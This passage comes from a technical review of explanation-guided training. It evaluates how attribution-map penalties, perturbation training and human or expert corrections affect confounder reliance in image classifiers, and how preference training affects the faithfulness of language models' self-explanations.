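| Region removal | Removes whole regions, highest scores first | Higher | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The new maps do better on insertion, the old ones do better on deletion, and region removal shows no difference. The gaps of 0.05 are smaller than the variation between the five groups of patients, so the safest conclusion is that the tests detected no change in faithfulness. The deletion and insertion scores would also both rise if the retrained network simply gave higher probabilities to partly erased images, regardless of how good its maps were.

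Both networks classified more than 94% of the pituitary tumour images correctly, but their maps pointed to the tumour in fewer than 13%. Earlier research found that information outside the tumour, such as the anatomy visible in the chosen slice, can reveal the tumour type in this dataset. The networks may have used this information, but Akter and colleagues did not test whether they did.

The study used one explainer and one random seed, and it did not measure the consistency that the loss was meant to improve. It also did not directly test human corrections, since it used no masks in training and had no controlled confounder. It does show that a network's maps can move toward the right place without clear evidence that the prediction depends more on that place.

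### Features that attract attribution because they stand out

Maps may also highlight a confounder that does not help a network predict the label. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained small convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs in three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. A pale watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the confounded version, and on half of each in the balanced version. The third version had no watermarks.

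What the networks learned depended on their training images. Those trained on confounded images had an AUC of 0.92 on similar images but only 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal. Those trained on balanced images scored about 0.89 in both tests.

The researchers then placed a watermark on every test image and computed the relative importance of the area $W$ that it covers:

$$\text{relative importance} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W}|\phi_i|}{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}|\phi_i|}$$

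In all three kinds of network, watermark pixels received about twice the average attribution, whether or not the watermark had been informative. Without a watermark, the same area received about the average. The presence of the watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in relative attribution, depending on the explainer, while whether the network had trained on confounded or balanced images explained only 2–3%.

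Part of this effect comes from how some explainers use pixel values. When Clark and colleagues re-encoded the same pictures so that dark pixels had high values, the watermark lowered the importance of its area under Gradient SHAP, under one version of layer-wise relevance propagation and, for most networks, under integrated gradients. This would be expected of methods that multiply by the distance from an all-zero baseline. Two other explainers still gave the watermark extra attribution, so the use of pixel values does not explain the whole effect. The study did not test input gradients, Grad-CAM or LIME, and it used one type of network.

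A high score on an uninformative watermark may still be accurate. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on balanced images may use the watermark to infer what the animal underneath looks like. Its output would then depend on the watermark even though the watermark carries no information about the label. Correcting this use could make the network worse.

The finding weakens any measure that counts highlighted confounder pixels, such as Friedrich and colleagues' wrong-reason score. If a watermark's pixels receive twice the average attribution, many of them will exceed a threshold set at the average, even in a network that never learned to use the watermark.

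Changes in the wrong-reason score are more trustworthy than its absolute level. The grey squares in Decoy MNIST stood out equally before and after the correction, so their salience alone cannot explain why the score for integrated gradients fell by more than half after training on counterexamples. Researchers still need a network for comparison, and one trained without the confounder may be the wrong choice. In the watermark experiment, networks that had never seen a watermark gave it the most attribution. A network trained with an uninformative watermark would be a better reference.

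### Why a gradient penalty can leave the reliance in place

Researchers have also changed networks' maps while leaving their predictions nearly the same. Even when they try to change both, they can fall short, because the slope can be zero at every training example while the output changes between those examples, as with the ten shades of the grey square. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem in detail.

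Suppose a confounder $z$ takes the whole-number values 0 to 9 in the training data, and the network computes

$$f(z) = z - \frac{\sin(2\pi z)}{2\pi}$$

The slope is $1 - \cos(2\pi z)$, which is 0 at every whole number, so the gradient penalty is 0 on all the training examples. But $f(z)$ equals $z$ at each of those points, so the network still relies completely on the confounder.

Smoothing the network helps because it limits how quickly the slope can change. If the slope can change by at most $K$ per unit of $z$, the output can differ by at most $K/4$ between neighbouring whole numbers where the slope is 0, so a small enough $K$ rules out the function above. Heo and colleagues prove a related result for a smooth statistical model, Gaussian-process regression, and demonstrate the effect on a small neural network with two inputs. With weak smoothing, the network's decision boundary did not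 depend on the confounder near each training point but curved in between. Strong smoothing straightened it. However, ordinary smoothing applies to every feature, including those the network needs.

### Training against changes to the masked region

Heo and colleagues instead train the network to give the right label when the marked features change. With $m$ equal to 1 for irrelevant features, they minimise

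$$\ell\bigl(f(x), y\bigr) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\bigl(f(x + \epsilon\odot m),\, y\bigr)$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction loss and $\kappa$ limits the change $\epsilon$ to each feature. The simplest approximation averages the loss over random noise. A second searches for the most damaging change in several steps. A third computes an upper bound on the damage, which works well only for small networks. All three act on predictions, unlike the later R4 method, which searches the same kind of neighbourhood for large gradients.

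They compared these methods on a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which a coloured decoy fills half of each image and can be on either side. They also used photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, with a uniform background in the test images, and the skin-lesion images with coloured patches. The table gives each network's accuracy, in percent, on the group where it did worst. The groups are the digits, the two classes of leaf, and three kinds of skin image: malignant, benign with a patch, and benign without one.

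| Training | Decoy digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Search for the worst change | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Upper bound | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Search + gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Upper bound + gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

The search and the upper bound clearly beat the gradient penalty on the leaves, but their advantage on the skin images was within the variation between the three training runs. On the digits, neither approach was enough alone, but combining them nearly solved the task.

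The gradients on the digits show that a clean map can be misleading. The typical size of the gradient in the decoy half was 0.0023 after the gradient penalty and 6.7, nearly 3,000 times as large, after training with the upper bound. Yet average accuracy was similar, at 72.5% and 68.1%. The penalty had also shrunk the gradients in the digit half, so the ratio of decoy gradients to digit gradients was higher after the penalty (0.26) than after training with the upper bound (0.05). Whether a map looks clean can therefore depend on how the software rescales it.

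The leaf experiment also suggests that a map can look corrected while the network still relies on the background. In three sample images, the gradient-penalty network's maps highlighted only the leaf. But when Heo and colleagues increased the noise in the background, that network's accuracy on its worst class fell from 66.1% to 34.8%. With the combined search and gradient penalty, worst-class accuracy fell from 67.2% to 50.8%.

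For the skin lesions, the gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign images without patches from 55.9% to 67.1% but lowered it on malignant images from 79.6% to 63.2%, a drop that the worst-group figure does not show. The network seems to have become more likely to call a lesion benign without getting better at distinguishing benign from malignant. With the combined search and gradient penalty, accuracy was 69.6% on benign images without patches and 70.4% on malignant images.

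Switching explainers did not solve the problem. A penalty on integrated gradients would detect the function $f(z)$ above, but in the decoy experiment it reached only 26.7% average accuracy, against 72.5% for the input-gradient penalty. On a small vision transformer, a penalty on attention maps reached 19.0%, while the search for the worst change reached 64.6%.

Perturbation training has its own weakness when the confounder covers many pixels. Heo and colleagues consider a linear model with $D$ irrelevant features that all equal the label in training, and one relevant feature that equals the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. If training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature, the weight on the relevant one is

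$$w_{\text{relevant}} = \frac{K}{K+D}$$

With $K = 10$, this is 0.5 for 10 irrelevant features but only 0.025 for 392, the number of pixels in half an MNIST image. With so many copies of the same clue, the model can average the noise away. Replacing the whole region with a different colour would prevent this averaging, because all its pixels would then mislead the model in the same way.

The better methods also take longer. In the skin experiment, training took 2.3 times as long with the gradient penalty, 4.9 times as long with the search, and 7 times as long with both.

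### Testing the behaviour directly

If a person can mark a confounder, they can often remove it and test the network directly, without needing a map as evidence of success. Heo and colleagues replaced the coloured patches on benign skin images with the patch's average colour, which looks like ordinary skin. Accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained with the search for the worst change, and from 98.5% to 81.6% for the one trained with the upper bound. Both networks evidently still relied on the patches. The difference between them was not visible in the main results, where their worst-group accuracy was almost the same, although the results varied widely between runs.

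Removing or adding a confounder can also disturb a network that does not rely on it. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares networks on clean images, on images from other sources, and on images in which the confounder is equally common in every class. Even a network trained on clean images did worse when tested on images with the artificial confounders. Falls in accuracy, like maps, should therefore be compared with those of a reference network trained on images where the confounder is present but does not help predict the class.

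Some confounders, such as the hospital or the direction of the X-ray, cannot be cut out of an image. Researchers can still collect test images in which the confounder's relationship to the disease is reversed, as Viviano and colleagues did. They can also use image generators. *RoentMod* (2025) introduces a model that edits chest X-rays, so researchers can change one finding and observe the effect on a classifier.

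All of these tests require someone to suspect the confounder first. Maps can still help with that, and have exposed visible confounders in medical networks before. But experts have to look through large numbers of them, as *RoentMod* notes, and a confounder that affects the whole image may never appear as a distinct region.

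## Language models: gains that carry over to new tasks but not to new explainers

A language model can explain an answer in words as well as through an attribution map, and the two may not match. The model might choose an answer because of one word in the question, then write an explanation that draws on different words. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025, revised July 2026), Admoni, Amir and colleagues trained models to narrow this gap. The models improved on question sets they had not trained on, but the improvement largely disappeared when the researchers measured it with a different explainer.

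In this method, attribution scores rather than people determine which explanations the model should prefer, so the results are direct evidence about transfer between explainers but only indirect evidence about human feedback. According to Admoni and colleagues, people could not easily supply the same signal, because they would need to know how much importance the model gives each part of the prompt, which even experts don't know for large models.

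### Comparing an answer with its explanation

In the experiments, the model first answers a multiple-choice question. A second prompt repeats the question, states the chosen option and asks for a brief explanation. An explainer then scores the words of the question twice, once for their contribution to the answer and once for their contribution to the text of the explanation. If the same words drove both, the two sets of scores should be similar.

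Earlier work measured this similarity with the cosine, which is the dot product of the two lists of scores divided by the product of their magnitudes. Admoni and colleagues prefer Spearman's rank correlation because one very large score can dominate both the cosine and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, hiding differences in how the two lists rank the other words.

The rank correlation also varied more than the cosine across the five explanations each model wrote per answer. For the larger of the two models, on one question set, the rank correlation averaged 0.05 for the worst of the five and 0.31 for the best, while the cosine went only from 0.076 to 0.085. The researchers consider the wider range a better training signal, but some of it could be noise. For unrelated rankings of 80 words, the expected gap between the best and worst of five is about 0.26, the same as the gap observed here.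 Running LIME twice on the same explanation would show how much of the range is real.

One example shows what the score is meant to capture. A model chose the answer "Mexico", and the words that contributed most to that choice included "Colorado", "two", "states" and "Mexico". Before training, the model's worst explanation mentioned a border with Chihuahua, which had nothing to do with those words. After training, its worst explanation mentioned Colorado's distance from Mexico.

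A high score doesn't guarantee that an explanation states the real reason for a decision. An explanation's attribution map shows which input words influenced its text, and a word can influence a text that never mentions it. Suppose a model rejects a job applicant because of the word "women's" in a CV, and the same word leads it to write that the applicant lacks leadership experience. The maps for the decision and the explanation would both highlight "women's", so the score would be high, but the explanation wouldn't mention the word.

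Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency*, argue more broadly that existing tests of written explanations, including their own, measure whether a model is consistent with itself, not whether its explanation is faithful. When they ran the tests on the same models and data, the results differed widely. Their own test compares SHAP scores for the answer with those for the explanation. Admoni and colleagues adapted it to LIME, which cut the time per example from about four minutes to one.

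### Direct preference optimisation

For each answer, the researchers ranked the five explanations by rank correlation and kept the best and the worst as a pair. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method that developers commonly use to train language models on people's choices between two responses. Let $x$ be the prompt, $e^+$ the preferred explanation and $e^-$ the rejected one. If $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a text, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the original model gives to it, the loss is

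$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(e^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(e^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The difference in brackets starts at 0 and grows as the preferred explanation becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Training on the preferred explanations alone, without the contrast, did not achieve comparable gains.

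LIME's scores determine the pairs before training begins but never enter the loss directly, so the model trains only on text. Training can therefore use an explainer that is slow and non-differentiable, which would be impractical with the penalties used on image networks. However, this training constrains the attribution maps only loosely, through whatever the preferred texts have in common.

The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model moves from the original. Values around 0.1 are common, but Admoni and colleagues used 5.1 to 5.6 for their larger model and 8.4 to 8.8 for the smaller one. With $\beta = 5$, once the preferred explanation has become 2.7 times as likely relative to the rejected one, that pair's influence on training has fallen to about 1% of its initial strength. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would still be 95%. The high values may be one reason the gains were small, especially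 in the smaller model.

The training is also meant to change only the explanations, not which words drive the answers, so a model that relied on a confounder would probably keep doing so. At best, its explanation would come to depend on the confounder too.

### Gains on the same questions and on new ones

The two models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, both trained to follow instructions. The question sets were ECQA, which tests common sense; ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, which contain school science questions; and CODAH, which contains questions people wrote to trip up language models. Scoring 23,290 answers with five LIME explanations each took more than 139,000 runs of LIME and hundreds of hours on graphics processors.

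The table gives the average rank correlation, multiplied by 100, for models that the researchers trained through LIME and checked with LIME.

| Test questions | Training questions | 8B before | 8B after | 3B before | 3B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | ECQA | 18.22 | 20.22 | 22.52 | 22.65 |
| ARC-Easy | ARC-Easy | 12.01 | 15.01 | 20.72 | 21.53 |
| CODAH | ECQA | 19.46 | 21.58 | 17.95 | 19.41 |
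| CODAH | ARC-Easy | 19.46 | 21.71 | 17.95 | 18.13 |
| ARC-Challenge | ECQA | 11.81 | 13.60 | 19.51 | 19.83 |
| ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | 11.81 | 13.87 | 19.51 | 19.83 |

The 8B model gained about as much on CODAH and ARC-Challenge as on ECQA, so its gains carried over to new questions. But all four sets are multiple-choice, and ARC-Challenge is a harder version of ARC-Easy, so the new tasks were similar to the old ones. The 3B model made clear gains on only some of the sets.

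The paper reports many of these gains as percentages, which makes them look larger than they are. An 11% gain on ECQA is a rise in correlation from 0.18 to 0.20. The worst explanations on ARC-Easy improved by a reported 96.8%, but their correlation went from −0.019 to 0.018, both practically zero. Even after training, the words that mattered to an answer were only weakly related to those that mattered to its explanation.

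A smaller check on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, adds little support. On ECQA, the worst explanations went from 10.83 to 10.87 and the best from 36.98 to 37.02, while the median fell from 24.16 to 23.24. Admoni and colleagues see the same qualitative pattern as in the Llama models, but changes of 0.04 on this scale are too small to establish one, and the median fell by more than 20 times that amount.

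The training did little harm to other abilities. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, changed by less than one percentage point. Three graduate students rated the plausibility of 80 explanations on a scale of 1 to 3, averaging 2.92 without the training and 2.88 with it. Because almost every explanation already sounded convincing before the training, a person choosing the more plausible of two would have given the model almost no information about which one matched its answer.

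### Checking with the other explainer

The researchers repeated the training with layer integrated gradients as the training explainer, then checked the models with LIME. Layer integrated gradients works on a layer inside the network, usually the one that turns words into numbers, because there is no halfway point between two words. The table again gives average rank correlations multiplied by 100.

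| Test questions | Training questions | 8B before | 8B after | 3B before | 3B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | ECQA | 17.68 | 17.73 | 19.36 | 19.23 |
| ECQA | ARC-Easy | 17.68 | 18.08 | 19.36 | 19.27 |
| ARC-Easy | ECQA | 13.65 | 13.17 | 17.30 | 17.33 |
| ARC-Easy | ARC-Easy | 13.65 | 13.51 | 17.30 | 17.45 |

Four of the eight scores rose and four fell, and the average change was −0.03. Admoni and colleagues report that the reverse, training through LIME, also produced negligible or inconsistent gains under layer integrated gradients. They attribute this to explainers capturing complementary aspects of a model's reasoning.

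The evidence is stronger for the 8B model. Its LIME scores in this check have a margin of about ±0.5, and training through LIME had raised them by 2 to 3 points, so the check would have shown a transfer of similar size. Training through LIME had raised the 3B model's scores by only 0.13 and 0.81 points on these question sets, and the check could easily have missed a gain that small. The untrained 3B model also scored more than 3 points lower in this check than in the main results on the same two question sets. Different test questions or settings probably explain this difference, but it is larger than any average gain from training.

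The way the pairs were chosen may explain the failure. Admoni and colleagues also compared how LIME and integrated gradients rank the five explanations of an answer. They report a top-1 agreement of about 0.2 and a top-3 agreement of about 0.6, which they describe as moderate. But two random rankings of five explanations put the same one first 1/5 of the time, so a top-1 agreement of 0.2 is no better than chance unless the figure already includes a correction for it. If top-3 agreement is the share of explanations that two lists of three have in common, chance gives 3/5. If it is a stricter measure that divides the overlap by the number of distinct explanations across the two lists, chance gives 0.46, and 0.6 is somewhat better than random.

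If the two explainers rank the explanations almost independently, the lack of transfer is expected. An explanation chosen for its integrated gradients score would, on average, score no better under LIME than the rejected one, so training on these pairs would not improve the model's LIME scores. The language models had no fixed target, unlike the experiments with decoy images, where the mask marked the same grey square whichever explainer the researchers trained through, and the scores of held-out explainers usually improved. Training only on pairs that both explainers rank in the same order would test this account, although few pairs might remain.

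Admoni and colleagues trained on the rank correlation alone, and they present improvements in the cosine as a sign that the method is robust. But both measures use the same LIME scores, so this does not rule out that the model learned to exploit peculiarities of LIME. If LIME consistently overrated some kind of word, explanations that exploited this could improve both measures. The cosine results are also weak. On the questions from the training sets, three of the four averages rose, but by only 0.05 to 0.17 on the scale of 100, with margins of 0.12 to 0.27. For the 8B model, the cosine fell slightly on CODAH, where the rank correlation had risen by more than 2 points.

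A claim that a model's explanations have become more consistent should therefore name the explainer. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* makes this case for a related property, the stability of attribution maps. In its experiments, three networks classified chest X-rays almost perfectly, with AUCs above 0.99, but their stability ranking reversed between explainers. InceptionV3 was the most stable under one variant of Grad-CAM, and DenseNet201 was the most stable under another.

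*Making LLMs Say What They Think* measures how well a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, agrees with the strategies that interpretability tools detect inside the model. It also trains the model to improve that agreement. Using evidence from inside the model avoids relying on how plausible the text sounds, but here too the gain may depend on the tools.

### Transfer between styles of explanation

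Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) report more encouraging transfer in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. Models trained to explain their predictions in one style also improved at explaining them in other styles. The models were Tulu-2 7B and 13B, versions of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. The tasks were judging the sentiment of social media posts, deciding whether one sentence implies another, and sorting news headlines by topic.

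The researchers built the training data by occlusion, replacing each word in turn with a placeholder. They took the word whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's own prediction and turned it into an example in each of three styles. For the post "I hate waking up early", the attribution style names the word "hate". The redaction style repeats the sentence with "hate" blanked out. The counterfactual style changes the sentence so that the prediction should flip, for instance to "I love waking up early". The researchers trained each model on about 50,000 examples in one style, mixed with 10,000 from its original training to keep it from losing other skills.

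The researchers tested each explanation by editing the text as the explanation indicated and rerunning the model, and the explanation passed if the prediction changed. This is closer to a behavioural test than comparing two attribution maps is. The table gives the percentage of one-word explanations that passed for the 13B model, before and after training on the same style and task.

| Style | Sentiment | Implication | News topic |
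|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 14.0 → 25.5 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |
| Redaction | 11.0 → 20.4 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 14.9 → 26.5 |
| Counterfactual | 30.3 → 59.5 | 24.3 → 19.2 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

Across both models, 15 of the 18 scores rose. A correct explanation can still fail the test, so the low pass rates do not mean that most explanations were wrong. For example, if a post has two angry words, removing either one may leave the prediction unchanged. Blanking out the most influential word flipped the prediction in only 30.4% of 1,000 sentiment examples from the 13B model's training data, so a pass rate of 25.5% is fairly close to the most that removing one word can achieve.

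Only the attribution style transferred reliably to new tasks. After training on sentiment in this style, the 13B model's pass rate rose by 11.5 percentage points on sentiment, 7.2 on implication and 4.4 on news topics. When the researchers let the models name as many words as they liked, attribution was again the only style that improved consistently, regardless of how many words the models named.

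Doi and colleagues also found gains across explanation styles. For example, a model trained to name the important word (attribution) became better at blanking it out (redaction) or reversing the prediction. The amount of evidence varies greatly between comparisons because they excluded explanations that broke the format rules. After training in the attribution style, only 175 of 5,000 redactions were usable on sentiment, and only one was usable on news topics. Four of the 18 cross-style comparisons rest on fewer than 50 explanations, but every comparison that tests transfer into the attribution style has at least 3,293 usable ones.

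The pass rate could also rise because training made the model's predictions less stable. More predictions would then flip when a word was removed, whichever word the explanation named, and this would look like transfer to every explanation style. After attribution-style training, the 13B model's accuracy on news topics fell from 81.5% to 59.7%, although the researchers describe accuracy as not significantly changed. Training on the correct topics instead raised accuracy to 90.5% and lowered the pass rate for attribution-style explanations from 18.5% to 9.9%, which fits the same concern. On sentiment, attribution-style training raised both accuracy and the pass rate, so a loss of accuracy cannot explain the gains there. Measuring how often removing a random word flips a prediction, before and after training, would show how much of each gain comes from unstable predictions.

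Doi and colleagues also considered whether the models had learned a trick suited to the test. The model trained on sentiment named words such as "not" and "hate" in that task, but "Iraq" and "Google" for news topics, so it had not memorised a fixed list of words. It could still have learned a simple rule, such as naming the word most typical of the predicted class. That rule would often pass the test without using any information about what drove the prediction.

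The two studies are compatible because they changed different things. Doi and colleagues varied the form of the explanation but based all three styles on the same influential word, which one explainer had selected. Their test also resembles that explainer, since both edit a word and see how the prediction changes. Admoni and colleagues kept the form the same and changed the explainer, and the gains disappeared. To compare the results directly, researchers could train a model to name the word with the highest integrated-gradients score, then check whether removing that word flips more predictions than it did before training.

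## What people's corrections contain and how reliable they are

In the decoy-image experiments, software generated the masks from the known position of the squares, and nobody drew a mask in response to a map. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a person who sees a Grad-CAM map would give the same correction as one who sees a LIME map of the same prediction.

The uncorrected network's scores suggest that the two corrections could differ. On Decoy MNIST, LIME highlighted about one and a half times as much of the square as Grad-CAM did, so people who marked only the highlighted pixels would mark more of it with LIME. A direct test would show different explainers' maps of one network to randomly chosen groups of people, then train a copy of the network on each group's masks. Each project below that involved people used only one kind of explanation, but they show what people mark and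 how accurately.

### What two experts marked

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* describes a correction by a plant physiologist. The network had to detect leaf spot, a fungal disease of sugar beet, in 2,410 images of small discs cut from healthy and infected leaves and placed on agar, a nutrient gel. The camera recorded many wavelengths, some invisible to people. The network's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each class, was 99%. But for infected leaves its Grad-CAM maps highlighted the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under healthy and infected leaves reflected light differently.

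The physiologist gave a single rule, that it is always wrong for the model to use the background. The researchers turned this rule into a mask for every image, covering everything except the leaf, and simulated the rest of the interaction. Her correction therefore contained no information about what the disease looks like. That may have been the most she could reliably give, because about half of the infected samples had no visible spots. The researchers note that even an expert can't be sure what a valid explanation would look like at an early stage of the disease.

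A rule like this probably depends less on the explainer than a hand-drawn mask does, because any map that made her suspect the agar could have led her to the same rule.

After the researchers trained the network with a Grad-CAM penalty, its accuracy fell to 95%, as expected if it had lost a useful clue. They then replaced the background of the test images with a uniform value. With the average background value, the corrected network scored 87% and the uncorrected one 81%. With the average value of whole images, the corrected network scored 82% and the uncorrected one 50%, the chance level for two classes. Both results are evidence of behavioural transfer, though the size of the benefit depends heavily on the replacement value.

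The same rule failed on ordinary colour versions of the images. The researchers tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 1,000, but none made the network ignore the background entirely. They suggest that colour images lack the wavelengths that best reveal the disease on the leaf itself. They also chose the penalty weight by looking at the corrected maps, so they judged success using the explainer used in training.

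In *Right on Time*, Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise defective production runs from sensor recordings of an industrial metal press. The speed of the press does not affect the quality of the parts, but it changes the recorded forces, and in the training data it differed between normal and defective runs. An expert identified the sections of the curve that vary with speed. Penalising integrated gradients in two of those sections raised test accuracy from 66% to 78%. The new maps still highlighted other irrelevant sections, and extending the penalty to four sections raised accuracy to 82%.

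The correction loop worked as intended here, because a second look revealed what the first correction had missed. However, a network trained on data without the speed confounder reached 95%, so either speed also affected parts of the curve that the expert had not marked, or the masks covered some useful information.

### How accurately people correct what they see

Neither project measured how consistently people give corrections. Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues studied this with 713 participants in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (AAAI 2026), testing whether the order in which people see good and bad explanations affects their feedback. Someone who sees many errors early might distrust the model afterward, while someone who sees few might accept too much.

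Participants looked at blurred photographs, each containing a face. A box supposedly showed which part of the picture had led a classifier to detect the face, but the classifier did not exist. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of the face's true box that the participant's final box covered.

In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 images, and 60% of the model's boxes were correct. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. The average accuracy of the feedback in the three groups was 0.76, 0.76 and 0.75. Order had a small effect on difficult images with misplaced boxes, where participants' boxes overlapped with the model's by 0.19 in the group that saw most errors early and by 0.24 in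 the other two. Early errors seem to have made people slightly less willing to follow the model.

In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 images and believed that the model had been updated in between. The share of correct boxes in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group, and the second session was the same for everyone. Accuracy in the second session averaged 0.78 in all three groups. For misplaced boxes it ranged from 0.68 to 0.70, a difference that was statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice. In both experiments, the groups gave the model almost identical ratings for accuracy and trustworthiness.

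Image difficulty mattered far more than the order. In the first experiment, accuracy was 0.88 on easy images and 0.62 on difficult ones. Some errors were unnecessary corrections. When the box on a difficult image was already correct, participants' final boxes overlapped with it by only 0.67 on average, although pressing "Confirm" would have given a perfect score. In a real correction loop, these mistakes would enter the training data. Selecting the images a network is least certain about could make the problem worse if people also find them difficult.

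These results may not carry over to attribution maps. A box has clear edges, almost everyone can recognise a face, and the participants did not have to decide which parts of a blurry heatmap counted as highlighted. The researchers also did not train a network on the feedback, so the experiments do not show how much the errors would harm one.

People seem to notice when an explanation contradicts a rule they know. The plant-disease researchers also ran an online study in which 106 people watched a simulated AI learn to classify tiny black-and-white images. Participants knew the correct rule, and the AI's accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. Their confidence that it had learned the rule also rose, except in the group whose explanations settled on the wrong pixels. That group also trusted the AI less overall than people who saw no explanations. But the explanations were two red dots on a grid of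 nine pixels, and participants didn't have to correct them.

### What happens when the mask is wrong

Friedrich and colleagues tested how much a mask's content matters by giving their correction methods faulty masks. Incomplete masks covered half of the correct region. Arbitrary masks covered a small rectangle at the middle of the top or bottom edge, containing no grey square and no part of the digit. The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an uncorrected network.

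| Correction | Digits: correct mask | Digits: incomplete | Digits: arbitrary | Clothing: correct mask | Clothing: incomplete | Clothing: arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| RRR-G | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| RBR | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
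| HINT, simplified | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |
| Counterexamples | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

A correct mask can raise accuracy because it identifies the confounder, or because the extra loss improves training in some general way. The arbitrary masks act as a control because they can help only in the second way. With CDEP, which penalises a region's contribution to the output, arbitrary masks raised accuracy on the digits by 17.8 points and correct masks by 18.2, so marking the square's location added only 0.4 points. With RRR, which penalises input gradients, it added 16.6 points.

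A person using CDEP could mark the wrong region, see accuracy rise and conclude that the correction was right. On the digits, empty masks, which mark nothing, raised CDEP's accuracy by only 3.5 points, less than the variation between runs. Marking a region evidently improved accuracy, but it hardly mattered whether the region was the right one. Friedrich and colleagues consider this a failed sanity check. On the clothing images, correct masks did 6.2 points better than arbitrary ones, so marking the right region may have helped more there.

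RBR lost an average of 22.1 points on the digits, but its runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39.6. These figures are roughly what would result if two of the five runs had collapsed to random guessing and the other three had gained about 9 points. Friedrich and colleagues also suspect a collapse. So a person who gave this method a bad mask might see no harm in one run and get a useless network in the next.

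Incomplete masks worked nearly as well as correct ones for four of the six methods on the digits. Friedrich and colleagues describe the two kinds of mask as nearly equal for all methods, but with incomplete masks RRR-G lost about half of the gain it had with correct ones, and counterexamples lost two thirds. On the clothing images, RRR kept 78% of its gain, RBR 55% and counterexamples 12%. So if an explainer highlights only part of a confounder, the effect would depend on how the training method uses the correction. With RRR, marking only the highlighted part of the square might sacrifice little of the gain.

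Kraus and colleagues tested the effect of random errors in feedback on two time-series datasets by marking random time steps or frequencies instead of the confounder. Performance fell only slightly when up to 10% of the feedback was wrong. In a separate test, feedback on 5% of the training examples was enough for a large improvement.

Random errors are a favourable case because they can partly cancel out. People who rely on the same misleading map may make the same mistake on every image. None of these tests covers such shared mistakes, or cases where a person marks a relevant feature, the digit itself, as a confounder.

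### "Ignore this" and "look here"

Feedback can mark what a model should ignore, as the plant physiologist's did, or where it should look, as the participants' did in the face experiments. *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2022) compared the two kinds on images of clothing with small added squares. One dataset had the squares in random corners, and the other had them in the same place in all images of one class. The masks were again ready-made, and training used Grad-CAM.

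They measured maps with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the map and the mask, divided by the sum of their areas. A good map should score high on the clothing and low on the square.

| Dataset | Feedback | Dice score, clothing | Dice score, square | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random corners | None | 0.27 | 0.05 | 87.7% |
| Random corners | "Look here" | 0.44 | 0.03 | 85.2% |
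| Random corners | "Ignore this" | 0.65 | 0.02 | 85.5% |
| Same place for each class | None | 0.21 | 0.04 | 88.0% |
| Same place for each class | "Look here" | 0.44 | 0.03 | 84.5% |
| Same place for each class | "Ignore this" | 0.70 | 0.04 | 86.2% |

Hagos and colleagues conclude that "ignore this" is the more valuable kind of feedback, and it did produce better maps of the clothing. But the networks without feedback were the most accurate on both datasets. Either they hardly relied on the squares, or the squares in the test images still matched the labels, so the test could not show whether the networks relied on them. In both cases, the experiment provides little evidence about which kind of feedback removes a confounder.

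The low scores for the square are inconclusive because the square covers only 16 pixels. A map that highlighted 300 pixels, including the entire square, would have a Dice score of 32/316, or about 0.10.

The comparison may also be less clear-cut than the labels suggest. The paper gives one formula for the explanation loss, which penalises highlighting inside the mask. That works for "ignore this", but to direct the network to the clothing, a clothing mask would have to be inverted, and the loss would then penalise highlighting anywhere else.

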